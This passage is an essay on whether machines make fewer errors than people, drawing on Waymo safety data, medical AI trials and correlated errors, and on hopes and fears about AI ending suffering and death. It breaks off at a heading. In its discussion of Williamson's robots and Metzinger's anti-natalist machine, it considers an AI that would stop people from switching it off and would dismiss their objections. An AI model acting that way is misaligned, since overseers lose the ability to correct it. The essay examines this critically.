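The two analyses agree on the overall difference but not on how often people crash. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues, who used a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and added an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Both choices are defensible. As a rough check, Waymo's higher figure for its own cars (0.67) is still 55 per cent below Teoh and colleagues' lower figure for people (1.49).

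Other features of the comparison could make Waymo's cars look safer than they are. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. But in Waymo's data, crashes that set off an airbag were also 82 per cent rarer, and its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison, which Waymo helped to produce, of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

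Raw crash counts can make driverless cars look worse than they are. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though the crash rate per million miles was falling.

The advantage also varies with the kind of crash. In Waymo's data, injury collisions with other vehicles were 96 per cent rarer at intersections but only 48 per cent rarer when one vehicle rear-ended another. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison, over 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections.

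A more serious limit is that all these figures describe one company, which chose to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 comparable driverless crashes for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but could not calculate a rate without its mileage. Fatal crashes are also still too rare to compare. Human drivers in the study had about one every 45 million miles, and at that rate Waymo's 271 million miles would produce only about six.

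Both analyses leave out freeways. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in every city where it had offered them. Waymo's record on city streets is strong evidence for the premise that a machine makes fewer errors than a person, but only on similar roads.

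### The 94 per cent claim

Supporters of driverless cars have often relied on much weaker evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, investigated a sample of 5,470 crashes. Its *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015) attributes the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 per cent of cases. Of those cases, it puts 41 per cent down to failures of recognition, such as not looking, 33 per cent to bad decisions and 11 per cent to poor control of the car.

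The critical reason is only the last event in the chain that led to a crash. If a driver glances at his phone just as a badly designed junction hides an oncoming lorry, the glance may be the critical reason, but a better junction might also have prevented the crash. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes NHTSA's warning against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Vice's *famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* recounts that NHTSA's website nevertheless promoted automated vehicles with the claim that 94 per cent of serious crashes are due to human error. The agency later dropped the claim. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the body that investigates American transport accidents, told Streetsblog (2022) that her investigators also look at the vehicle, the road and the regulators.

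Even a correct figure for the share of crashes due to human error would not show that machines err less, because it leaves out all the driving that went well. Smith (2013) pointed out in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that people can be amazing drivers, and the human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study covered about 246,000 miles for each crash in the police records. Smith also pointed out that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer, so a car with no driver can still crash because of a design error.

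### Doctors, machines and both together

In medical diagnosis, AI has beaten doctors most dramatically in tests on written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which a doctor or an AI system reads a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and names the disease. Microsoft's system was right 80 per cent of the time, or 85.5 per cent when set up for accuracy regardless of cost. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent.

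The doctors could not consult colleagues, books or a search engine, as they normally would with a puzzling patient. They were also generalists, and such cases usually go to specialists. Every case was unusual enough for a medical journal to publish. A system that suggested a rare disease for every patient might do well on these cases and badly in a clinic where most people have something minor.

Doctors who work with AI often do worse than the AI does alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors gained more in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system that compared the doctor's assessment with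 its own and set out where they differed. Doctors who used it scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without it and 90 per cent for the AI alone.

Patients benefit even less from these systems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked.

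Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. To see how a loss can arise, suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in 12. If she is right in 4 of those and wrong in 8, the pair is right in only 86.

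Written cases have known answers, but in breast screening a woman with a clear result goes home, and nobody checks whether the screening missed a cancer. Bail decisions have the same problem. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In one, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, a program marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Because missed cancers can show up later, the researchers then counted the cancers diagnosed before the next round of screening.

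Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with the program caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and produced about the same rate of false alarms. The program also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. But some of the extra cancers it found may have been too slow-growing ever to cause harm. A radiologist also still read every scan, so the trial supports using the program to help radiologists but not to replace them.

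*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in ordinary clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a program that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors among these clinicians than among the others. OpenAI, whose model the program used, took part in the study. The reviewers saw only the records, so if the program prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, their care could have looked better than it was.

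### When every copy makes the same mistake

An average error rate does not show how errors cluster. Suppose that a thousand doctors see one patient each, that each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that their errors are independent. They will make about 100 errors, and almost always between 70 and 130. Now suppose that one program assesses all thousand patients, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about all of them, perhaps because of an unnoticed fault, and a 95 per cent chance of being wrong about none. On average it makes 50 errors, half as many as the doctors, but it has a 5 per cent chance of making 1,000.

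Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If n deciders each err with probability p, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the expected number of errors is np whatever the correlation is. The variance is:

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the thousand independent doctors, this gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 errors. But doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their errors may be correlated, and a correlation of only 0.01 would raise the standard deviation to about 31. For the program, where the correlation is 1, the standard deviation is about 218.

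If every error does the same amount of harm, an average of 50 errors is still better than 100. But suppose hospitals can cope with 200 errors at once and each one beyond that does three times the harm. The doctors still cause about 100 units of harm on average, while the program, despite making half as many errors, causes 0.05 × (200 + 800 × 3) = 130.

A second opinion is also worthless if it shares the first one's errors. Two doctors who each err 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, will both be wrong about only one patient in 100. Two copies of a program that errs 5 per cent of the time will both be wrong about five in 100, because they make the same mistakes. Combining judges who make different mistakes improves accuracy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues compared groups of doctors, groups of language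 models and mixed groups on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were the most accurate, because the doctors often got cases right that the models missed, and vice versa.

Waymo's cars share software, so they can make the same mistake. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of them entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame in November 2026, after corrections that should have prevented this. Shared software also allows one repair to reach every car at once, while human drivers have to learn separately, but the repair may not work. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles because some passed stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent this. Waymo told Reuters that it had received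 no citations for this since March.

### Who chose the measure

A claim that a machine errs less than people depends on what someone has decided to count as an error. When California banned Waymo from its freeways, the company pointed out that the construction-zone incidents on one route had involved no injuries or collisions. The regulator called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. Both statements can be true, because a crash rate doesn't include a car that drives through a closed work zone and hits nobody.

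Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or passing within inches of pedestrians. Few of these incidents would appear in a count of injuries. But nobody keeps a similar list for human drivers, so the analysis cannot show that robotaxis make such manoeuvres more often than people do.

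The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A city deciding whether to license robotaxis has good reason to use the average, because the cars would replace all kinds of drivers, but a sober, careful driver should compare a robotaxi with her own driving before choosing to ride in one.

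Someone also has to choose whether to compare crashes per mile or total crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could do more harm overall if they added enough traffic. By Waymo's figures, though, the number of injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

A machine can score well on a measure that almost nobody would defend. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment, and it did so accurately. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised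 the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

In the bail study, a judge's decision to release a risky defendant because he was the only carer for two children would count as an error if the defendant then missed his court date. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other aims that judges might have, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, and found that the program could still do better. But court data cannot cover everything that a judge might properly care about, such as the children in this example.

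The premise that what matters is making fewer errors is strongest where nearly everyone would measure errors the same way, as with deaths and serious injuries on the road. Waiting for a better machine also has a downside there. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which estimated that introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The premise is weakest where the decision is mostly about which measure to use, as when a committee must decide which of two patients gets a kidney.

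### The person left to supervise

A common compromise is to let the machine decide and have a person watch it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why this often works badly. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they do not know how to automate, which is often the hardest part.

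The operator has to watch for faults, but people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. She also has to judge whether the machine is deciding correctly, although the designers installed it because it decides better than she does. When it fails, she must take over in an abnormal situation, often with little time and only a vague idea of what the machine has been doing. A machine that handles 99 cases out of 100 leaves her with a hundredth of her former practice, and the one case she gets is rarely typical. Researchers have since measured such losses of skill.

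Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that drivers of partly automated cars on sale today also tire of supervising their cars and often trust them too much.

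Driverless taxis still depend on remote staff. Waymo's cars can request help from them in unusual situations, so the staff see mainly the cases that are difficult for the software. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later explained that its staff could not keep up with so many requests at once.

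## The hope of ending pain and death

Some people hope that machines will end disease, ageing and suffering, as well as reduce mistakes. They often don't distinguish the hope that machines will find the means, such as new drugs or genetic treatments, from the hope that machines will have the authority to decide how to use those means and for what purpose. If a machine found a way to repair the father's brain, he could speak for himself again and his daughter would not have to decide about his life support, whereas a machine with authority over his life support would make that decision for her.

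### Abolishing suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. In his 2007 talk *The Abolitionist Project*, published on HedWeb, he argues that better living conditions cannot achieve this, because each person's mood tends to return to a partly inherited level. He thinks even eternal youth and unlimited wealth would leave people about as happy as hunter-gatherers were.

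Pearce considers three ways to raise that level: electrodes in the brain's reward centres, better drugs, and genetic changes. Electrodes would give constant pleasure, so people would stop noticing whether things were going well or badly, and would have little interest in raising children. He prefers genetic changes that keep the ups and downs but move the whole scale upwards. He tells Raal (2025), in an interview in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, that today's feelings range from −10 to +10, and imagines a range from +70 to +100. Someone who touched a hot stove might drop from 95 to 70, which would make her pull her hand away, but she would still feel better than anyone does now.

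Pearce's evidence that circumstances matter little to happiness is weak. He cites studies in which people were about as happy six months after a paralysing accident as before it. But the psychologist Richard Lucas, who followed large samples in Germany and Britain, reported in 2007 that severe disability lowered people's satisfaction with life for years. It is also unclear whether a fall in pleasure could protect people from injury as pain does. In 2019 doctors described a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who felt almost no pain or anxiety. She had lived an ordinary and cheerful life, which supports Pearce, but she often burned or cut herself without noticing.

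His moral argument starts from the fact that agony takes priority over everything else for the person in it. He concludes that all suffering deserves that priority, since nothing makes one person's agony more important than another's. This is a good argument for relieving agony wherever it occurs. It gives much less support to abolishing mild disappointment, which does not feel urgent even to the person who has it.

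### Abolishing death

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case against ageing in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002). A dragon demands a daily tribute of old people, which eventually reaches 100,000. The king builds railways to deliver them efficiently. Wise men say that the dragon has its place in nature and that being eaten gives human life its meaning. When engineers propose a missile that could kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality calls the plan an affront to human dignity. Then a small boy says he wants his granny back, and the public sides with the engineers.

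Bostrom argues that people invent reasons to accept what they cannot change, and may keep repeating them once they can change it. That explains why someone might defend death with bad arguments, but it does not show that every defence of death is bad. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably tedious for anyone whose character stayed the same. If he was right, people would need a way to end very long lives, but this is not a reason to accept death from heart disease at 70.

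Artificial intelligence has a much larger part in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) than in Bostrom's story, where no machine makes decisions. Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist and runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a system that is cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Because such discoveries tend to come from a few gifted people and often could have been made years earlier, he thinks much more intelligence could produce them at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

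Amodei's list of possible results includes the prevention of nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method and expects to be wrong in the details. The lifespan forecast has the weakest support. He notes that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, but concedes that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, whereas doubling it again would require slowing ageing. Trials of drugs against ageing could take decades unless researchers find reliable early signs that a drug is working, because even the cleverest researcher cannot make cells and patients respond faster.

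### What AI had done for medicine by late 2026

The achievement that best supports Amodei is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020 the organisers of a long-running competition tested it independently. They gave AlphaFold and its rivals proteins whose shapes had not yet been published, and AlphaFold was far more accurate than the others. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, though with a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers look for a drug, but they still have to find one and test it.

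Evidence about drugs that AI helped to design comes largely from the companies that make them. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a randomised trial that the company published in 2025, 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while 17 patients on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and was designed mainly to test safety.

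The Swedish trial of breast screening is the strongest independent evidence from patient care. Screening with AI found more cancers, but the trial has not shown that fewer women died. None of this is close to the century of progress in a decade that Amodei forecasts, but it does not refute him, because his forecast begins only when much more capable systems exist.

### The price of a year's delay

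If machines will one day prevent most deaths, delaying them means that people die who could have been saved. The king in the fable faces a small version of this problem. His engineers offer to fire the missile a week early, which would save 700,000 people if it hits. If it misses, building another will take four years, during which the dragon will eat about 146 million people. The king orders another week of checks. On those figures, he is right to wait if the checks reduce the chance of failure by more than about half a percentage point.

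A cruder calculation shows what is different about AI. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that a machine would save them all, but that finishing it a year sooner adds r to the chance that it kills everyone alive. Haste then saves 60 million people and costs, on average, r × 8.2 billion. The two are equal when:

r = 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

At any smaller added risk, haste saves more people than it kills on average. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

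| Assumption | Added risk at which a year's haste breaks even |
|---|---|
| The machine saves everyone who would have died that year | 0.7% |
| The same, but the machine has a 20% chance of killing everyone even after the extra year | 0.6% |
| The machine has a 50% chance of finding cures, which would prevent half of all deaths | 0.2% |
| Cures give each person saved 10 more years, while a catastrophe takes 40 years from each victim | 0.2% |
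| A catastrophe also prevents 10 future lives for each person now alive | 0.07% |
| A catastrophe also prevents 1,000 future lives for each person now alive | 0.0007% |

Neither slow cures nor very long lives change the first answer much. If cures arrive ten years after the machine, finishing it a year sooner still brings them forward by a year. If cures let people live for centuries, the people saved by finishing sooner gain centuries, but the victims of a catastrophe lose the centuries they would have had if the machine had been finished a year later.

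Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most careful version of the argument. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette. He begins by comparing an immediate launch with no launch. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If launching led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, so x must be below about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

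The figure of 97 per cent is so much higher than 0.7 because it compares launching now with never launching. Nobody has to choose between those two, and Bostrom's main interest is in how long to wait while researchers make the machine safer. In his basic model, people should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and s is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile when s is high, because the risk falls a lot in that time. When s is very low, the risk barely falls and people die in the meantime.

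Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 per cent, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives people 40 more years on average. But he also puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, only about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. The figures differ because most people alive today will die decades from now, whereas a constant rate gives them the same chance of dying every year. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of more than three. The table applies his formula to a machine that starts with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone.

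| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the 11-year wait should be slightly shorter. But Bostrom's conclusion that fairly short delays are usually best depends heavily on how quickly safety work progresses, which nobody knows.

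He adds that caring less about the distant future or disliking gambles with one's life generally favours waiting, while a large improvement in the quality of life favours haste. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until it exists and then pausing, often for some months or a few years, before its full release. But he warns that a badly designed pause could push the work towards less careful countries or become a permanent ban, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

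### Replies to the case for haste

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. On this *person-affecting* view, nobody is wronged by never being born, so a catastrophe is bad because of the people it kills. Anyone who thinks the loss of future generations matters in itself will reach a very different answer, as the last two rows of the first table show. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he has left out other important factors too.

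The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a launch would impose its risks on everyone, including people with little to gain. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year and so, by the crude calculation, should accept at most that much added risk to launch a year earlier. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year could accept 10 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, including the old, the sick and the poor, favours an earlier launch. He concedes that an old person may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

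It therefore matters who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more. An ageing head of a company or a state might therefore launch a machine that most people would want to delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has something to gain from haste.

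The argument also assumes that people can get the cures only from a machine that might kill everyone. If narrower programs, such as successors to AlphaFold, could find treatments for ageing, people could have most of the benefit without most of the danger. Bostrom accepts that this would weaken the case for haste. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer machine, since most of them would live to see it.

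All of this concerns the means of ending pain and death. A machine that found the cures and let people decide how to use them would save as many lives as one that governed people. Anyone who wanted to give the machine authority as well would have to show that its designers can state what people want, that people mostly want freedom from pain and death, and that people should accept the conclusions of a wiser machine. Three well-known thought experiments challenge these claims.

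### Robots that guard people from harm

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), an inventor called Sledge builds robots after a terrible war and orders them to serve people and guard them from harm. They reach a small town, where they take over all the work and forbid anything risky, including driving and using sharp tools. A man called Underhill watches his daughter give up the violin because the robots play so much better. The robots drug people who are still unhappy, or operate on their brains. Sledge tries to destroy his robots and fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes he invented them. Underhill, afraid he will be next, assures them that he is happy.

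Williamson attacks the claim that designers can state what people want. His robots work as designed and without malice, but their instruction, which sounded good to a man who had just lived through a war, leaves out the freedom to take risks. The mistake becomes permanent because the robots have authority over the people who might correct it and regard objections as symptoms to be treated.

Defenders can answer that Sledge was a bad designer. A better instruction would count the loss of freedom as a harm, and Amodei, for one, wants people to control their own bodies and choose how to live. Pearce could add that unusually cheerful people tend to be energetic and curious, so a happier population need not be idle. These replies to the story are fair, but once freedom counts as well as safety, someone has to decide how much danger a person may choose, and a machine with authority over ends would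 decide that too. Giving people an off switch would not be enough, because a robot that must prevent all harm has a reason to stop them from using it. The designers would also have to make the robot accept being switched off when it expected harm to follow.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes in her brain and believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her next experiences. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things as well as experience doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person rather than a body in a tank.

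If he was right, a machine that made everyone feel wonderful could still leave out much of what they cared about. This is an argument against the claim that freedom from pain and death is most of what people want. Nozick then imagined a *result machine*, which would achieve in the real world whatever a person wanted. He thought people would object to that as well, because the machine would be living their lives for them. The result machine is closer than the tank to what Amodei hopes for. It is also less obviously objectionable, since few people with malaria would mind if a machine discovered the cure.

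One reply is that people refuse the tank because they are attached to the lives they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half wanted to stay. Most should have left if contact with reality mattered to people above all else. But people also seem to care about more than the quality of their experiences, since most find Nozick's original offer repellent.

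Pearce told Raal that escaping into such a machine would be morally repugnant while the world still has profound problems, though he sees nothing wrong with it once those are solved. He also points out that people whose genes made them happier could go on living in the real world, with real friends and real work. He thereby answers Nozick's objection to the tank, but he also concedes that a good life may include more than pleasant feelings, because otherwise there would be no reason to prefer his plan to the tank.

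### A kind machine that recommends extinction

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger supposes that the designers have succeeded. The machine in Metzinger (2017), *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, understands human values better than people do, respects them fully and has no hidden aims. It reasons roughly as follows:

1. Conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, and their lives almost never contain as much good as bad.
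2. People feel that it is more urgent to relieve suffering than to make happy people happier, so their deepest value is to reduce suffering.
3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. It would therefore be best for future conscious beings on Earth if they never existed.

The machine also knows that people will reject this conclusion. Metzinger attributes their rejection to *existence bias*, an evolved drive to prolong their lives almost no matter what. He does not predict that anyone will build such a machine. He notes that *anti-natalists*, who think it is bad to bring people into existence, generally want people to stop having children and do not want to kill anyone. *Better never to kill?* describes a small movement called efilism, whose ideas raise the question of whether the last humans should end all other conscious life before they die out. Most anti-natalists find that idea abhorrent.

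Metzinger challenges the claim that people should accept the conclusions of a wiser machine. He also shows that the hope of ending pain can conflict with the hope of ending death, because a machine whose only goal was to end suffering might have no reason to end death.

Each step of the machine's reasoning is open to challenge. Metzinger admits that the first may be false, or that the machine might make it false by helping people change their brains, much as Pearce proposes, although wild animals would still suffer. The second step is hasty. People help an injured person before cheering up a contented one, but most also think a life with some pain is well worth living. Relieving suffering can therefore be more urgent even if happiness can make up for it.

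Lukas Gloor, a researcher who himself gives priority to reducing suffering, objects to the story's setup in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He points out that the machine's conclusions depend on what its makers meant by ethics. If they had it learn people's values from what people choose, it could never discover an existence bias, because people choose to live. If they had it work out what people would want on reflection, as Yudkowsky proposed, they would first have to decide how to settle conflicts within each person's values. Gloor also thinks the machine's reasoning leaves out people's goals, which can matter to them apart from how they feel.

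He asks whether people should rule out such a conclusion in advance. Doing so may protect a prejudice, as it would have if slaveholders had forbidden a machine to question slavery, but otherwise people may have to accept a verdict unrelated to anything they value. Gloor would accept the machine's view if it could persuade people by honest argument. That seems the right test for advice, but a machine with authority would not have to persuade anyone. It could dismiss every objection as existence bias, as Williamson's robots dismiss every complaint as a symptom, and nobody could then convince it that it was wrong.

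Pearce thinks that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and he told Raal that he would press a hypothetical switch that ended all suffering, even if it ended the world. Yet he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life, because he expects that to prevent more suffering in practice. A machine built with his values but without his caution might press the switch, which is a good reason to have such a law.

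### Help with means, authority over ends

The best argument for moving from one hope to the other is that human approval is slow. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in about two months instead of nine. If cures for everything were ready, up to five million people would die during each month of deliberation. A machine that judged drug safety better than regulators could save many of them by approving the cures sooner.

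But this argument only supports letting a machine decide whether a drug meets a standard that people have set. Regulators could also change the standard or speed up their own work. The machine would not need to decide how much risk is acceptable for an extra year of life, or whether a patient who is tired of treatment should have more. In the fable, engineers know how to kill the dragon, but the public and the king decide whether to try and when to fire.

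The line is harder to maintain when a treatment changes what people want. HedWeb's talk looks forward to genetic changes that would increase empathy and might remove jealousy. A jealous man who took such a treatment would probably be glad of it afterwards, as Sledge was after his operation. The man's later approval cannot show that the treatment was good for him, so the decision has to rest on what he understood and wanted beforehand. A machine that only offered such treatments would still influence that decision through which treatments it developed and how it described them. People who wanted the machine's help but did not want it to decide for them would need other sources of advice and time to refuse.

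## The fear of becoming obsolete

A machine able to find cures for ageing would probably do many other things better than people, and some people fear that this would make them obsolete. They may mean any of three things. A person is *no longer needed* when a machine does her work well enough and more cheaply. She is *no longer the best judge* when a machine decides better than she does. She may also *feel unworthy* compared with things that people have made, whether or not a machine has taken anything from her.

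The daughter at the bedside could face any of these without the others. If the hospital makes its program a strong default, the hospital no longer needs her, even if she knows her father better than the program does. If the program predicts his wishes better than she does, she is not the best judge of them, though the hospital may still want her to decide. She may also feel that her memories of him don't matter compared with the program's percentage, although relatives predict patients' wishes about as accurately as the early prototype did.

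Pollsters mostly ask about jobs. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed. But in another Pew survey published that year, only 32 per cent of workers thought AI would mean fewer opportunities for them personally.

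Many people also fear that AI will weaken human abilities. In Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53 per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16 per cent expected it to make them better. More also expected it to worsen people's ability to make difficult decisions than to improve it. This fear of losing good judgement is different from believing that machines already judge better.

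### Promethean shame

The German philosopher Günther Anders called the feeling of unworthiness *Promethean shame*, after the Titan who gave people fire. In 1942, as a refugee in California, he went with a friend to an exhibition of new machines. The friend lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of how clumsy they were compared with the machines. Anders wrote about this shame in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956). Christopher John Müller's English translation, which Against the Current (2026) calls superb, appeared only recently.

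Akarinohon's *Günther Anders* quotes Anders as saying that people are embarrassed "that we were born and not manufactured." Nobody designed the human body, and engineers can't bring out a better model every few years. Products also have a kind of immortality that people lack, since an identical light bulb can replace one that fails.

Anders thought this shame could lead people to give up decisions, and he took an example from the Korean War. By his account, General Douglas MacArthur proposed measures that might have started a third world war, and the American authorities took the decision away from him and gave it to a computer, whose calculations went against his proposals. Anders thought people had humiliated themselves by trusting a calculation above human judgement, though he did not want MacArthur to get his way. The story is historically doubtful, since President Truman had his own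 political and military reasons to overrule MacArthur.

Fear of inferiority can also make people refuse to delegate. In *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Eugina Leung, Gabriele Paolacci and Stefano Puntoni found that people who strongly identified with an activity, such as fishing or cooking, were less keen on products that automated the skilled part of it, because they wanted the result to be their own doing.

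Leah Chong and colleagues found the opposite response in *Human Confidence in Artificial Intelligence and in Themselves* (2022), an experiment with chess puzzles. Whether people took a program's advice depended on their confidence in themselves rather than their trust in the program. They often blamed themselves for bad results the program had caused, and so kept relying on it. In the delegation rule, shame lowers a person's estimate of p, her chance of being right, and pride raises it, but neither changes how often she is right.

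Some experiments count against Anders. In *Psychological Reactions to Human Versus Robotic Job Replacement* (2019), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni asked people whether a robot or another person should take over a job. People tended to prefer a human replacement for others' jobs but a robot for their own, because being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less. They still thought a robot was the greater threat to their economic future. So people may fear machines mainly because machines could make them unnecessary, and feel most ashamed when they compare themselves with other people. Anders might not have minded this result much, since *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists exaggeration among his methods, and he could have been drawing attention to a feeling that was still rare.

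### Go after AlphaGo

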